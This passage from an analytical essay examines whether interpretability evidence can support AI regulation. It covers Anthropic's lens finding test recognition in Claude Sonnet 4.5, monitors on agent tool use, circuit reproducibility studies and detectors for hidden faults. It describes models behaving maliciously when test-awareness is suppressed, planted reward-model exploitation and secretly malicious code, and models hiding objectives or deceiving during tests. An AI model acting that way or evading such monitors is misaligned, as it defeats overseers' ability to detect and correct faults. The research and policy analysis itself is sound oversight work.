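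$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Averaging over many texts separates what the vector generally makes the model say from how the model uses it in any one text. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens listed "halfway" and "done" at suitable points, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

Results from the tool support what the system cards reported about tests. In some tests, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had not shown before. This is a second way of detecting that a model recognises a test, but the evidence comes from the same company and partly from the same model, so it is not independent confirmation.

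Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on models with planted faults. One had learned to appeal to the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For this model, the lens listed "reward" and "bias". For another, trained to write malicious code, it listed "secretly" and "trick". These words fit the faults well, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. Someone who didn't might not see the significance of "trick" in a long list of words.

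The paper also suggests how a developer could act on such findings. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement. This result is more relevant to training a model than to deciding whether to release it.

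Unless researchers extend it, the lens identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as giving an approximate and incomplete picture of what the model represents.

The paper received more outside attention than a typical experiment in a system card. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from experts the company invited. Two of them, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, discussed the work with one of the researchers over several rounds, and the paper changed partly in response to their questions. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), compares the findings with a theory of consciousness they helped develop, but does not check whether the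 lens would find a fault before release. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model, which shows that other people can use the method, but nobody can check the results for Claude this way without its weights.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published

OpenAI's persona study, which found a feature behind emergent misalignment, is as detailed as anything in Anthropic's cards. But it examined models deliberately trained on bad advice, and OpenAI did not use the results in its case for releasing a model. The decline in monitorability that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra concerns the chain of thought, which is text the model writes, rather than its activations.

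Google DeepMind has used activations for a more limited decision. Its probes for cyberattack requests affect what happens to a single request once the model is in use. Such a probe is easier to evaluate than a claim that a model recognizes tests, because people can label a set of requests and count the mistakes. But Google gave only a brief overview of its tests in its safety reporting for Gemini 3 Pro. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi contrasts this with the 150 pages Anthropic published about Opus 4.5, though he complains that both companies mention tests without giving the results.

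The comparison covers only what the companies publish. OpenAI or Google may examine a model's internals before release without publishing the findings, and Anthropic may leave some of its findings out of its cards.

### Two Barclays analysts try it on a bank's problems

A few people outside the AI companies have adapted these methods to their own work. Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, who work in quantitative analysis at the British bank Barclays, wrote two papers about language models in finance. In the first, *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), they looked for biased language in loan texts. They picked out features of an open-weight Google model that were active on biased sentences, then calculated what share of a text's feature activity came from those features. If the share was too high, the system flagged the text for review.

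This works in the five invented examples that Tatsat and Shater show. "Loan denied due to high default rates among female entrepreneurs" scored 0.36 and was one of three flagged texts. The two acceptable texts scored 0.25 and 0.28. But five sentences are too few to estimate how often the system would be wrong, and the gap between 0.28 and 0.36 is not large. The system also looks for biased wording, so it could miss a language model that gave women lower ratings but wrote neutral refusals. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that financial firms had not widely adopted such methods, and state that their views are not necessarily those of Barclays.

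Tatsat and Shater's second paper, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), proposes a monitor that reads a model's activations just before an AI agent uses a tool. It averages the activations over the last 32 tokens and converts them into autoencoder features from several layers. A probe on these features then estimates the probability that the agent needs a tool.

A second probe rates the risk of the coming action as low, medium or high. If the first probe indicates that a tool is needed but the agent is about to answer without one, the software could pause the agent. If the second probe gives a high rating, the software could block the action or ask a person to approve it. These checks would happen before the agent acts, whereas an ordinary log records a mistake only afterwards.

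Tatsat and Shater found that a probe on the raw activations predicts better than one on autoencoder features, as Google DeepMind's researchers had found for harmful requests. Tatsat and Shater still prefer the features because a reviewer can see which ones triggered a warning, whereas the raw probe gives only a score. Their choice is reasonable if someone has to investigate every warning, but less attractive if the main aim is to stop as many bad actions as possible.

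They set the most important features to zero to see whether the monitor's verdict changes. They point out that this tests only the monitor. Showing that the features cause the model to use a tool would require changing them while the model is running.

The risk ratings would also miss some serious mistakes. Looking up a record usually counts as low risk, while sending a message counts as high risk. The loan agent that opened the wrong person's credit file would probably get a low rating at that step, and a high one only when it sent the refusal letter. The high rating would still come in time if the employee who had to approve the letter also checked the file.

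Tatsat and Shater intend the monitor to inform decisions about one action at a time and to work alongside ordinary tests. Their paper describes experiments and sketches how a company could use the monitor on working agents, but it does not show that Barclays relies on the method to approve or run its own agents. The bank does have formal rules for generative AI. *Barclays built a risk framework for GenAI from scratch* describes a system with 35 controls, introduced in early 2026, in which eleven teams help assess proposed uses.

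Another bank could repeat the Barclays experiment, which is an advantage over the studies of Claude. Tatsat and Shater tested their monitor on two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, using public data and autoencoders that others had already published. However, a bank that rents a closed model could not use the monitor.

### What the reader of a system card has to take on trust

Readers of the Sonnet 4.5 card can check whether its conclusions follow from its figures. The test with random features, for instance, is a good reason to take the suppression results seriously. But readers can't repeat the experiment, because neither the weights nor the autoencoder is public.

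Some important details are also hard to judge from a written account. Software labelled the features, and people changed some of the labels. If "fake or suspicious content" is a poor description of that feature, suppressing it shows less about test recognition than it seems to. Other software excluded runs in which steering had made the output nonsensical, and a reader cannot check whether it excluded the right ones. Researchers also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 for the analysis that didn't involve steering, because the final version mentioned tests so often that too few runs without such mentions were left. The reader has to assume that the two versions are similar in this respect, although the earlier one reacted more strongly to suppression.

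The researchers who make these choices work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic discloses many of them, including that it tuned the steering by trial and error. It recommends making such examinations a standard part of testing before release, but outsiders would not necessarily carry them out. An authority with access to the weights could rerun the experiment, but it would have to choose its own directions, steering strengths and scenarios, and it might get a different rate of misbehaviour.

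## Would two examiners of the same model reach the same finding?

Most of the evidence comes from small models, and the most direct test used GPT-2 small and sentences like the one that ends in "Mary". In an August 2026 preprint, the independent researcher Ajay Pravin Mahale asked whether circuits found in that model could support a statement in an Annex IV file, the technical documentation that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. He imagined two competent analysts using the same software on the same model but choosing different defensible settings. In most cases, they would file different statements.

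### 15,840 ways to look for one circuit

Anyone who searches for a circuit must choose, for example, how to measure the model's output and which random seed to start from. Mahale listed seven such choices. Every option he included came from a published implementation, and together they allowed 15,840 combinations. He published his plan before running the analyses, so he couldn't change it without anyone noticing after seeing the results.

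A program then turned each circuit into a short structured statement that covered where the circuit lay in the model's layers and roughly how large it was. The program always produced the same statement from the same circuit, so two statements could not differ merely in wording.

Mahale measures disagreement in two ways. The flip rate $F$ is the share of all pairs of analyses that lead to different claims. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses support claim $c$, then

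$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The modal share is the fraction of analyses that support the most common claim:

$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}$$

Suppose ten analyses split 6, 3 and 1 between three claims. Of the 45 pairs, 6 × 3 + 6 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 27 disagree, so the flip rate $F$ is 27/45, or 0.6. The modal share, 6/10, happens to be the same. If the other four analyses had all supported one rival claim, $F$ would have been about 0.53 and the modal share would still have been 0.6.

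Mahale proposes that a provider file a claim only if the modal share $\pi^*$ is at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of dissent the authority will tolerate. An authority that accepts one dissenting analysis in five requires a modal share of at least 0.8, so the claim in the example fails.

GPT-2 small did worse than the example. Only 7,561 of the 15,840 combinations produced a claim. Most of the rest gave circuits that failed a threshold Mahale had set in advance, and one of the software's seven search objectives did not run on this task. The most common claim came from 41.1% of the successful analyses, and the second most common contradicted it. A provider could file the most common claim only if an authority were willing to accept a statement that nearly 59% of those analyses did not support.

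| What the analysts agree on beforehand | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| The size of the circuit, which the claim then leaves out | 27.1% |

Of the seven choices, the metric mattered most, but fixing it removed less than a fifth of the disagreement. Size mattered even more, though Mahale did not count it among the seven because it results from the threshold rule. He warns that size distorted several of his overall figures. Even with size held fixed, about one pair in four disagreed.

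### How much weight can one preprint bear?

The study has one author, has not been peer reviewed, and covers one task on a model from 2019. Mahale has preregistered a repeat on Pythia-160m, another small model with a different architecture, using 924 combinations, and has specified which results would count against his finding. He had not run the repeat when he published. He doesn't claim to know whether larger models would produce more or less disagreement.

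He also drew the link between circuits and law himself. Annex IV does not require a circuit, and no authority has said what a statement based on one should contain. The choice of what to record greatly affects the result. A program that recorded only whether the model detects a repeated name might have found far less disagreement, while one that listed every attention head would probably have found more.

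Some of the analyses may also be less defensible than their settings. Mahale reports that the circuits' accuracy rose with their size from 51% to 95%. If the task is to choose between two names, 51% is about chance, and a competent examiner who noticed this would be unlikely to put the circuit in a file. Excluding such circuits could change the flip rate. Mahale argues that the true rate is higher than his because he left out at least one defensible method that his software lacks, but a new method could also agree with the majority and lower the rate.

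Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random ones of the same size. With 20 connections, the flip rate was 34% for discovered circuits and 66% for random ones, and the discovered circuits remained more stable at 50, 100 and 200 connections. For small circuits, the search therefore seems to find something real about the model. But from 500 to 2,000 connections the random circuits were more stable, and at 1,000 and 2,000 they all led to the same claim, so a stable claim doesn't prove that the search has found anything.

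Mahale also develops Glassbox, an open-source toolkit that he presents as a way for a bank's machine-learning team to audit a credit model for the AI Act. This interest could bias him, though it isn't obvious in which direction. His result makes it harder to sell a single circuit as proof of compliance, but it helps anyone who offers to measure how stable a circuit is.

A weakness of the filing criterion is that it counts analyses as if they were independent votes. The provider in the example above could add ten minor variations on the majority's settings. If they all agreed, the modal share would rise to 16/20, and the claim would pass at 0.8 although nobody had learned anything new about the model. Mahale requires a citation for every option, which makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. The analyses can also agree on a wrong finding if they all share the same flaw.

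Analysts' choices probably affect findings outside interpretability too. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI agents to redo 324 finance papers with many alternative settings. For 304 claims about the direction of an effect, an average of only 25% of the alternatives supported the published claim. This figure isn't comparable with Mahale's 41.1%, which is the share for the most common claim rather than a published one. A low share also doesn't make a claim false, because a defensible setting can add noise that hides a true effect.

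### An 87% that could have been over 100%

Wang and colleagues reported that their "Mary" circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's performance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much of that figure depends on the way it was measured. The score compares the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names when the circuit runs alone, $F(x)$, with the same gap in the full model, $M(x)$:

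$$\frac{F(x)_{\text{right}} - F(x)_{\text{wrong}}}{M(x)_{\text{right}} - M(x)_{\text{wrong}}} \times 100$$

To run the circuit alone, researchers have to replace the activations of everything outside it. Wang and colleagues replaced those of whole components with their averages. But they had described their circuit as a set of connections between components, so Miller and colleagues also tried replacing only the connections outside it, which they considered a better test of the original hypothesis. The median score was then well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does, so it is hard to call the circuit a faithful copy. The score was lower when they replaced activations at every word, not just at the positions the circuit left out, and when they took the replacement activations from single sentences instead of an average.

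The score also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 2. If we average the gaps first, the circuit scores 2.5/2.5, or 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average the percentages, it scores (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit, and that scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

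None of these choices is plainly a mistake. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven published studies and found that no two were identical. They also use a tiny Transformer to show why there may be no neutral choice. Researchers had compiled it from a known program instead of training it, and at each point in a text it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are x's. The only useful information that one of its connections carries is each character's position, which is the same in every text. If we replace what this connection carries with its value from another text, the model still has the position and still works, so the connection seems irrelevant. But if we replace it with zeros, the model loses the position and fails, so the connection seems essential.

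Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. For the "Mary" sentence, replacing activations with zeros helps show what makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all, while replacing them with averages from similar sentences shows how it picks the right name. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the known circuit in the compiled model. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods' results with the circuit for the kind of replacement the methods used, all three had found it perfectly.

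This weakens Mahale's result somewhat. If some of his settings lead analysts to answer different questions, those analysts do not really contradict each other. But an official who reads only the statement in the file would not know which question it answers unless the provider had specified it.

Examiners also cannot settle a dispute simply by choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automatic search methods with 30 random seeds for each task and compared circuits of equal size found by the same method. The circuit with the higher score sometimes matched the intact model less well on new texts.

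### Does a model have only one circuit for a task?

Two examiners of the same model can find different circuits for the same behaviour, so it can be a mistake to speak of "the circuit". Suppose two neurons both detect that an applicant has low income and high debt, and the network recommends refusal if either is active. One examiner might keep only the first neuron and another only the second. Both circuits would reproduce every recommendation, even though they have no neuron in common.

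Even if the examiners agreed on the neurons, they might disagree on the procedure. One could say that the network counts the applicant's problems and refuses the loan once there are two, and the other that it checks income first and looks at debt only if income is low. Both descriptions fit all four rows of the loan table. But if the bank added a third kind of problem, such as a short employment history, only the first description would cover how to count it.

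Méloux and colleagues (2025) systematically examined whether a network can have more than one valid explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Méloux's team trained small networks on logical functions and listed every explanation that met the field's usual criteria. They tried both finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Both approaches gave many valid answers. Several circuits made no errors, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people might accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour or lets them control it, instead of insisting on a unique one.

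The same thing happens in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a search that penalises each new sub-network for overlapping with those already found. It produced two sub-networks that both completed "Mary"-type sentences perfectly but shared only 4.1% of their parts. (The overlap here is the number of shared parts divided by the number that appear in either.)

Mahale found a similar median overlap of 4% between his circuits without trying to make them different, but the overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size. A circuit of 20 connections that lies entirely inside a circuit of 500 overlaps with it by only 4%, even though the two do not conflict.

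Not every behaviour seems to have a backup circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models handle the difference between living and non-living things. For each model, the researchers found a circuit, removed its connections and searched again. The second circuit recovered almost none of the behaviour. A backup could still exist if it were spread over many more connections, or if a different search would find it. The result also doesn't contradict the pair with 4.1% overlap, since two circuits can differ almost everywhere and still rely on the same few essential parts.

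### Different circuits, perhaps the same computation

If two circuits do the same thing in the same way, it may not matter that the examiners drew different diagrams. Bayat Makou and colleagues make the best case for this. They used a copying task in which a model reads a random sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on five word samples, four from different frequency bands and one mixed. Running one search method three times for each combination of model and sample produced 75 circuits.

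The circuits looked specialised because those for rare words differed from those for common words and, in most of the models, were larger. But repeated searches with words from the same frequency band also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three repeats.

The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered by adding the connections found in only one band to a core shared by all the circuits. Specialised connections would have helped mainly with words from their own band, but these helped the other bands 81–97% as much. Circuits also did about as well on words drawn for another repeat as on those drawn for their own. When the researchers swapped activations between bands in the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, as it would if both bands used the same internal code. The researchers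 call the apparent difference between the circuits "phantom specialization".

A test that finds no difference might just be a poor test, so they also trained small Transformers that had to use two different rules depending on a cue. The method detected the difference in these models.

Mahale replies that his circuits cannot be interchangeable, because they don't get the same examples right. Pairs of his circuits agreed on whether an example was solved in 60.3% of cases. To see how much of this is luck, he uses Cohen's kappa:

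$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuits' successes were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Mahale's value is 0.015, so chance alone would have produced agreement of nearly 60%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues report higher agreement, 78–93% for models above the smallest size, but their circuits were also more accurate, averaging 88–96% in those models. Two circuits with unrelated errors that are each right 88% of the time agree in $0.88^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 79\%$ of cases, and at 96% accuracy they agree in about 92%. Raw agreement in either study therefore reveals little about whether two circuits fail on the same examples, so evidence for a shared computation has to come from the experiments with shared connections and swapped activations.

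Bayat Makou and colleagues kept their search settings fixed and changed the words, while Mahale kept the task fixed and changed the settings. Two examiners who follow the same protocol may well find equivalent circuits even if two who follow different protocols do not. Copying a random sequence is also among the simplest tasks for a language model, and the only other language task that supports the claim is subject–verb agreement, tested in a smaller repeat. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat a single discovered circuit as identifying a unique mechanism.

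Repeating the search helps. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping the connections that appeared in most repeats raised accuracy by about five percentage points. In *The Parliament in the Model*, Parekh extends this by varying the attribution method, the examples and the importance threshold, and keeping only connections that appear in more than half of the runs. This gives examiners a result they can both reproduce. But if the runs differ as much as Mahale's did, few connections may pass, and someone has to check that those few can still perform the task.

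More generally, Méloux's group found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) that estimates of a component's importance vary a lot between inputs of the same kind, and that faster approximations vary more. Every search method they tested gave unstable circuits. They recommend resampling the examples many times and reporting how much the circuit changes, as a pollster reports a margin of error.

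### Agreement is easier to get from vague findings

Two examiners will agree more often if their findings are less specific. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Circuits made of large components, such as whole feed-forward blocks, were consistent across sets of examples, but circuits for unrelated tasks consisted largely of the same blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but varied from one set of examples to another.

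An examiner of the bank's language model could report with some confidence that certain blocks in the middle layers matter to loan recommendations, and a second examiner would probably confirm it. But if the same blocks also matter when the model corrects spelling, the finding is nearly useless to an official who wants to know what counts against applicants. The neuron-level account might answer that question, but the second examiner might not find the same neurons.

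Mahale's figures fit this pattern. Once circuits had 5,000 connections or more, every analysis at a given size led to the same claim, probably because circuits this large reach into most of the model's layers, so the same description fits whatever the circuit does. An authority that looked only at the modal share would rate such a claim as excellent evidence.

A regulator does not always need an account of the model's internals. Two examiners may disagree about which attention heads carry a piece of information and still agree that deleting an applicant's surname changes the model's recommendation. Anyone who can run the model often enough on the same applications can repeat that test.

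### A dispute that took a third paper to resolve

Researchers have disagreed about how the same network works, and peer review did not prevent it. They were studying small networks trained on group operations. A group is a set of operations, such as the ways of rearranging five cards, that can be combined to give another operation in the set. A network learns, for example, which single rearrangement has the same effect as two done in sequence. Each such problem has an exact answer, and mathematicians know the structure of groups very well, so these networks should be an easy case for interpretability.

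Lan and colleagues describe how two peer-reviewed papers that both looked credible reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism these networks use. Chughtai and colleagues published the first account in 2023, and Stander and colleagues published the second in 2024. In 2025, Wu and colleagues brought the two under one framework and found that each was partly right, but that differences in the experiments had made them impossible to compare directly.

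The disagreement led to a better explanation, which is encouraging for science but would be less useful in an enforcement case. The dispute lasted about two years, although it concerned networks far simpler than a chatbot. An official with only the first two papers would have had no good way to choose between them, and might have assumed that one must be wrong.

### When one examiner works for the provider

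So far we have assumed that both examiners are honest. But a provider that wants its system approved has an interest in which finding is filed. People can also manipulate attribution methods so that an explanation looks harmless while the model relies on something it shouldn't.

But Bordt and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that a provider can exploit the ambiguity of explanations without designing its model to deceive any particular explanation method. They consider cases in which the party that explains a decision and the person affected by it have opposing interests. The provider wants an accurate model and explanations that neither the person nor an examiner can contest. It can choose among many explanations because no single one is the true one, even if everyone accepts the algorithm's limited view of the world.

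The refused loan applicant had two true counterfactuals, one about her income and one about her debt. A bank that would rather not discuss how it collects income data can always give her the one about debt.

Bordt and colleagues wrote about explanations of decisions, but their reasoning also applies to circuits. Suppose one defensible analysis in ten gives a claim that the provider likes. If the provider tries 20 analyses chosen at random, its chance of getting that claim at least once is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. It could then file the result and describe the settings honestly. An examiner who repeated the analysis with those settings would get the same finding but learn nothing about the 19 analyses that the provider left out.

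## How could regulators use such evidence, and what should the law ask for?

Regulators can act on weaker evidence for some purposes than for others. A finding about a model's internals may be too weak to justify a fine but good enough to help decide which company to inspect first. Regulators could use such findings for five purposes, each needing stronger evidence than the one before: choosing what to investigate, reconstructing an incident, checking a developer's claim, certifying that a system meets the rules, and showing that a dangerous property is absent.

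### From choosing cases to certifying systems

Suppose an authority oversees 1,000 models, 100 of which have a hidden fault, but can examine fewer than 100 thoroughly. It has a detector that reads activations, catches 40% of the faulty models and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. The detector flags 40 faulty models and 45 sound ones. If the authority examines those 85, it will find 40 faulty models, compared with about eight or nine if it picked 85 at random. So even a detector that misses most faults is useful for choosing which models to examine, because a false alarm only takes time to follow up. The authority should also examine a few unflagged models at random, because otherwise it won't learn what the detector misses.

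Reconstructing an incident takes better evidence, because the finding has to be true of one particular event and someone may have to pay for the damage. Much of this work relies on records rather than activations. ISACA's *The AI Audit Trail*, an opinion piece from an association of IT auditors, argues that auditors, lawyers and regulators want proof of what happened, such as whether a request was authenticated and used authorised data, and don't need "abstract debate about model internals". That is right for the loan agent that opened the wrong person's credit file, since the log is enough to expose the mistake. Internals become relevant when the log shows no errors but the recommendation still makes no sense. If the company has kept the same version of the model, an investigator could then run it on the stored input and alter its activations to see what changes the result. The investigator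 can't rely on a circuit that matches the model only on average, because it may be wrong about this event.

When a developer makes a claim, such as that its loan model ignores surnames, an examiner can refute it with one solid counterexample. Confirming it is harder. The examiner should choose the test texts and settings independently, since the provider may have picked the ones that gave the answer it wanted. The claim also has to be precise. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, suggest that it should state what the model reliably does and in what context, so that an examiner can decide for each test whether the model did it. "Our model is safe" does not qualify. (Both researchers work at Lexsi Labs, a company in this field, so they have an interest in regulators asking for more evidence of this kind.)

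A certificate needs stronger evidence still, because people will rely on it instead of checking the model themselves. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, expect certification bodies, insurers and large buyers to rely on evidence from inside models. An insurer, for example, might base a premium partly on the robustness of the circuits behind a model's safe behaviour. The evidence has to cover every use the certificate covers, and a second examiner has to be able to reproduce it. The circuits Mahale found in GPT-2 small would not have met these requirements. Further training can change the mechanism, so a certificate should apply to one version of a model and lapse when the developer changes the weights.

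### What a clean result is worth

Showing that something is absent is the hardest of the five, because the authority has to rely on the detector finding nothing. Take the same 1,000 models. The detector gives a clean result to 855 of the 900 sound ones, and also to every faulty model it misses. How much a clean result means therefore depends on the share of faults it catches:

| Share of faults caught | Faulty models with a clean result | Sound models with a clean result | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
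|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 855 | 10 in 865, about 1.2% |
| 40% | 60 | 855 | 60 in 915, about 6.6% |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of models have the fault, and the detector catches a share $s$ of them and raises false alarms on a share $f$ of sound models, then

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Before the test, the chance of a fault was 10%. A clean result from the weaker detector lowers this by only about a third, although that detector was good enough for choosing cases. If the authority approved 50 models a year because their results were clean, about three a year would be faulty with the weaker detector, and about one every two years with the better one. Whether either rate is tolerable depends on the fault. An authority might accept one faulty model every two years if the fault were a bias in tone, but not if the model would help someone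 make a biological weapon.

The authority can't learn what share of faults the detector catches by running it on ordinary models, because a faulty model that the detector misses looks the same as a sound one. Suppose the detector flags 135 of the 1,000 models. We would expect that number if 10% of the models were faulty and the detector caught 90% of those, but also if about 24% were faulty and it caught 40%. The chance that a model with a clean result is faulty would be 1.2% in the first case and about 17% in the second, and the authority couldn't tell from the number of flags which case is real.

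The only way to measure directly what share of faults a detector catches is to test it on models with known faults. Researchers did this when they planted an objective in a model and asked teams to find it, but one model is far too few. A detector that catches only 90% of faults would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding on 29 faulty models in a row, so an authority that wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 90% needs at least 29 straight successes. The planted faults should vary in kind, and people trying to defeat the detector should plant some of them. Otherwise the measured rate may apply only to faults that are easy to find.

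Published figures often don't measure how well a test identifies faulty models. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and raised false alarms on 1% of honest ones. These rates apply to individual answers, so we can't put 95% into the formula above as if the probe caught 95% of faulty models. An honest model that gives 1,000 answers would set off about ten alarms, so an authority could not fail a model for a single alarm. A model with a hidden objective might also give no deceptive answers during the test, so the probe would have nothing to detect.

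### Should regulators judge behaviour instead?

Experience in medicine suggests that regulators could do without explanations. In a 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Evidence that it worked was enough to justify its use. He argued that we should hold AI in medicine to the same standard, and that demanding explanations could make the systems less accurate without making patients safer.

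Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott questioned whether the explanations are achievable in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compared large models with other complex systems, such as the weather, which nobody expects to explain with a short list of parts and their functions. They still recommended studying models' internals, but from the top down, starting with broad patterns in a model's activations instead of single neurons and circuits.

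Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, because the methods miss things and it is very hard to show that they have missed nothing important. But he had similar doubts about behavioural tests, and wanted to use interpretability as one of several layers of protection.

Tests of behaviour have an advantage over accounts of mechanisms because they use the system itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access in AI auditing, argues that examiners should always have at least black-box access, partly because the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. An examiner who finds that changing a surname reverses a refusal doesn't need to interpret any features inside the model. Such tests also work for any kind of model.

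But each test result is certain only for the inputs the examiner tried. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system has too many possible inputs for examiners to understand it from its answers alone, so they have to guess which inputs matter. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the flaw.

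The comparison with medicine is weakest where a model can recognise a test, because a drug such as aspirin acts the same way in a trial as it does at home. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model hiding a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They add that regulators of aircraft and medical devices know fairly well how these products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit what can happen to them. Regulators of advanced AI do not yet have that knowledge, or similar limits to rely on.

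Tests of behaviour can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *Auditing the Audit* that checks on whether a benchmark measures what it should can fail without anyone noticing. For instance, software meant to alter the test questions may leave them unchanged, which would make a model look robust. When the researchers checked their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two models, they could not treat the result for any of the ten benchmark-model pairs as confirmed.

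It makes more sense to match the method to the claim than to use one method for everything. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for checking limits on bias and for showing that a model has some ability, since one success proves the ability. Such tests are also mostly sufficient for loan decisions, because a bank makes thousands of them and can later see who repaid. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests insufficient for showing that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. Evidence from a model's internals may not be sufficient for this either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers who mostly work on methods for studying internals, finds it unclear whether current methods are adequate for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

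Where neither kind of evidence is good enough, an authority can require safeguards that limit the damage whatever the model is like, such as an employee's approval before the loan agent sends a letter. Seth and Sankarapu rightly object that these safeguards help only until they fail, but an authority can at least test whether employees really review the letters.

### What would examiners need?

What examiners can find depends heavily on what a company lets them see. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

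- With black-box access, examiners can enter inputs and read the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of tokens or certain activations.
- White-box access covers the weights, all activations and gradients, and lets examiners fine-tune the model.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and tested the system, including code, training data and internal test results.

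White-box access is useful for more than interpretability. Gradients help examiners search efficiently for inputs that make the model misbehave, and fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities the model does not normally show. But Casper and colleagues treat information about training as a separate kind of access, because someone with only the weights can't see what data the model learned from. They also want examiners to state what access they had. A finding of no problems means much less if the examiners could only type questions into a chatbot.

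Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws and other governance documents from around the world and found that many assume evidence that independent examiners could not obtain, a mismatch they call the "audit gap". They checked only four of the documents against the primary legal text, and they published before the European Commission gained its powers to inspect weights and system state in August 2026. Those powers narrow the gap in the EU, at least formally. Examiners elsewhere still depend mostly on access that developers offer voluntarily, which is nearly always limited to testing behaviour.

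A company has good reason to protect its weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. Casper and colleagues describe safeguards for giving examiners access. A developer can let them run any computation they like through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, have them work in a secure room, and bind them by legal duties like those that auditors have in other industries. Seth and Sankarapu propose a secure enclave, which is hardware that keeps the model sealed while the examiner's program runs on it. They say this is feasible today for probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It isn't yet practical for the largest models, so examiners would probably have to study those on the developer's own computers.

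Expertise is also scarce. Orgad and colleagues note that using these methods requires a detailed understanding of model internals and specialised software, while policymakers need system-level summaries of fairness or compliance. The authority therefore needs someone who can translate technical findings into such summaries. The available tools don't help much with this. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, based on interviews with 35 practitioners and a review of more than 400 audit tools, found that the tools focus on evaluation and do little to help people discover harms or communicate results.

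Independence often conflicts with access. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) sorts assessments by their breadth and the assessors' independence, and finds that each approach trades off access against credibility. A company's own staff have full access but a reason to overlook problems, while outsiders are more independent but see less. One solution is for the authority to choose the examiners and the company to pay them, so that examiners' future contracts don't depend on giving a favourable result. There would still be few candidates. Seth and Sankarapu observe that the organisations with experience of examining advanced models are largely American and British, and call for a more varied pool that includes institutions from the countries whose rules are at issue.

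### Turning a finding into an audit

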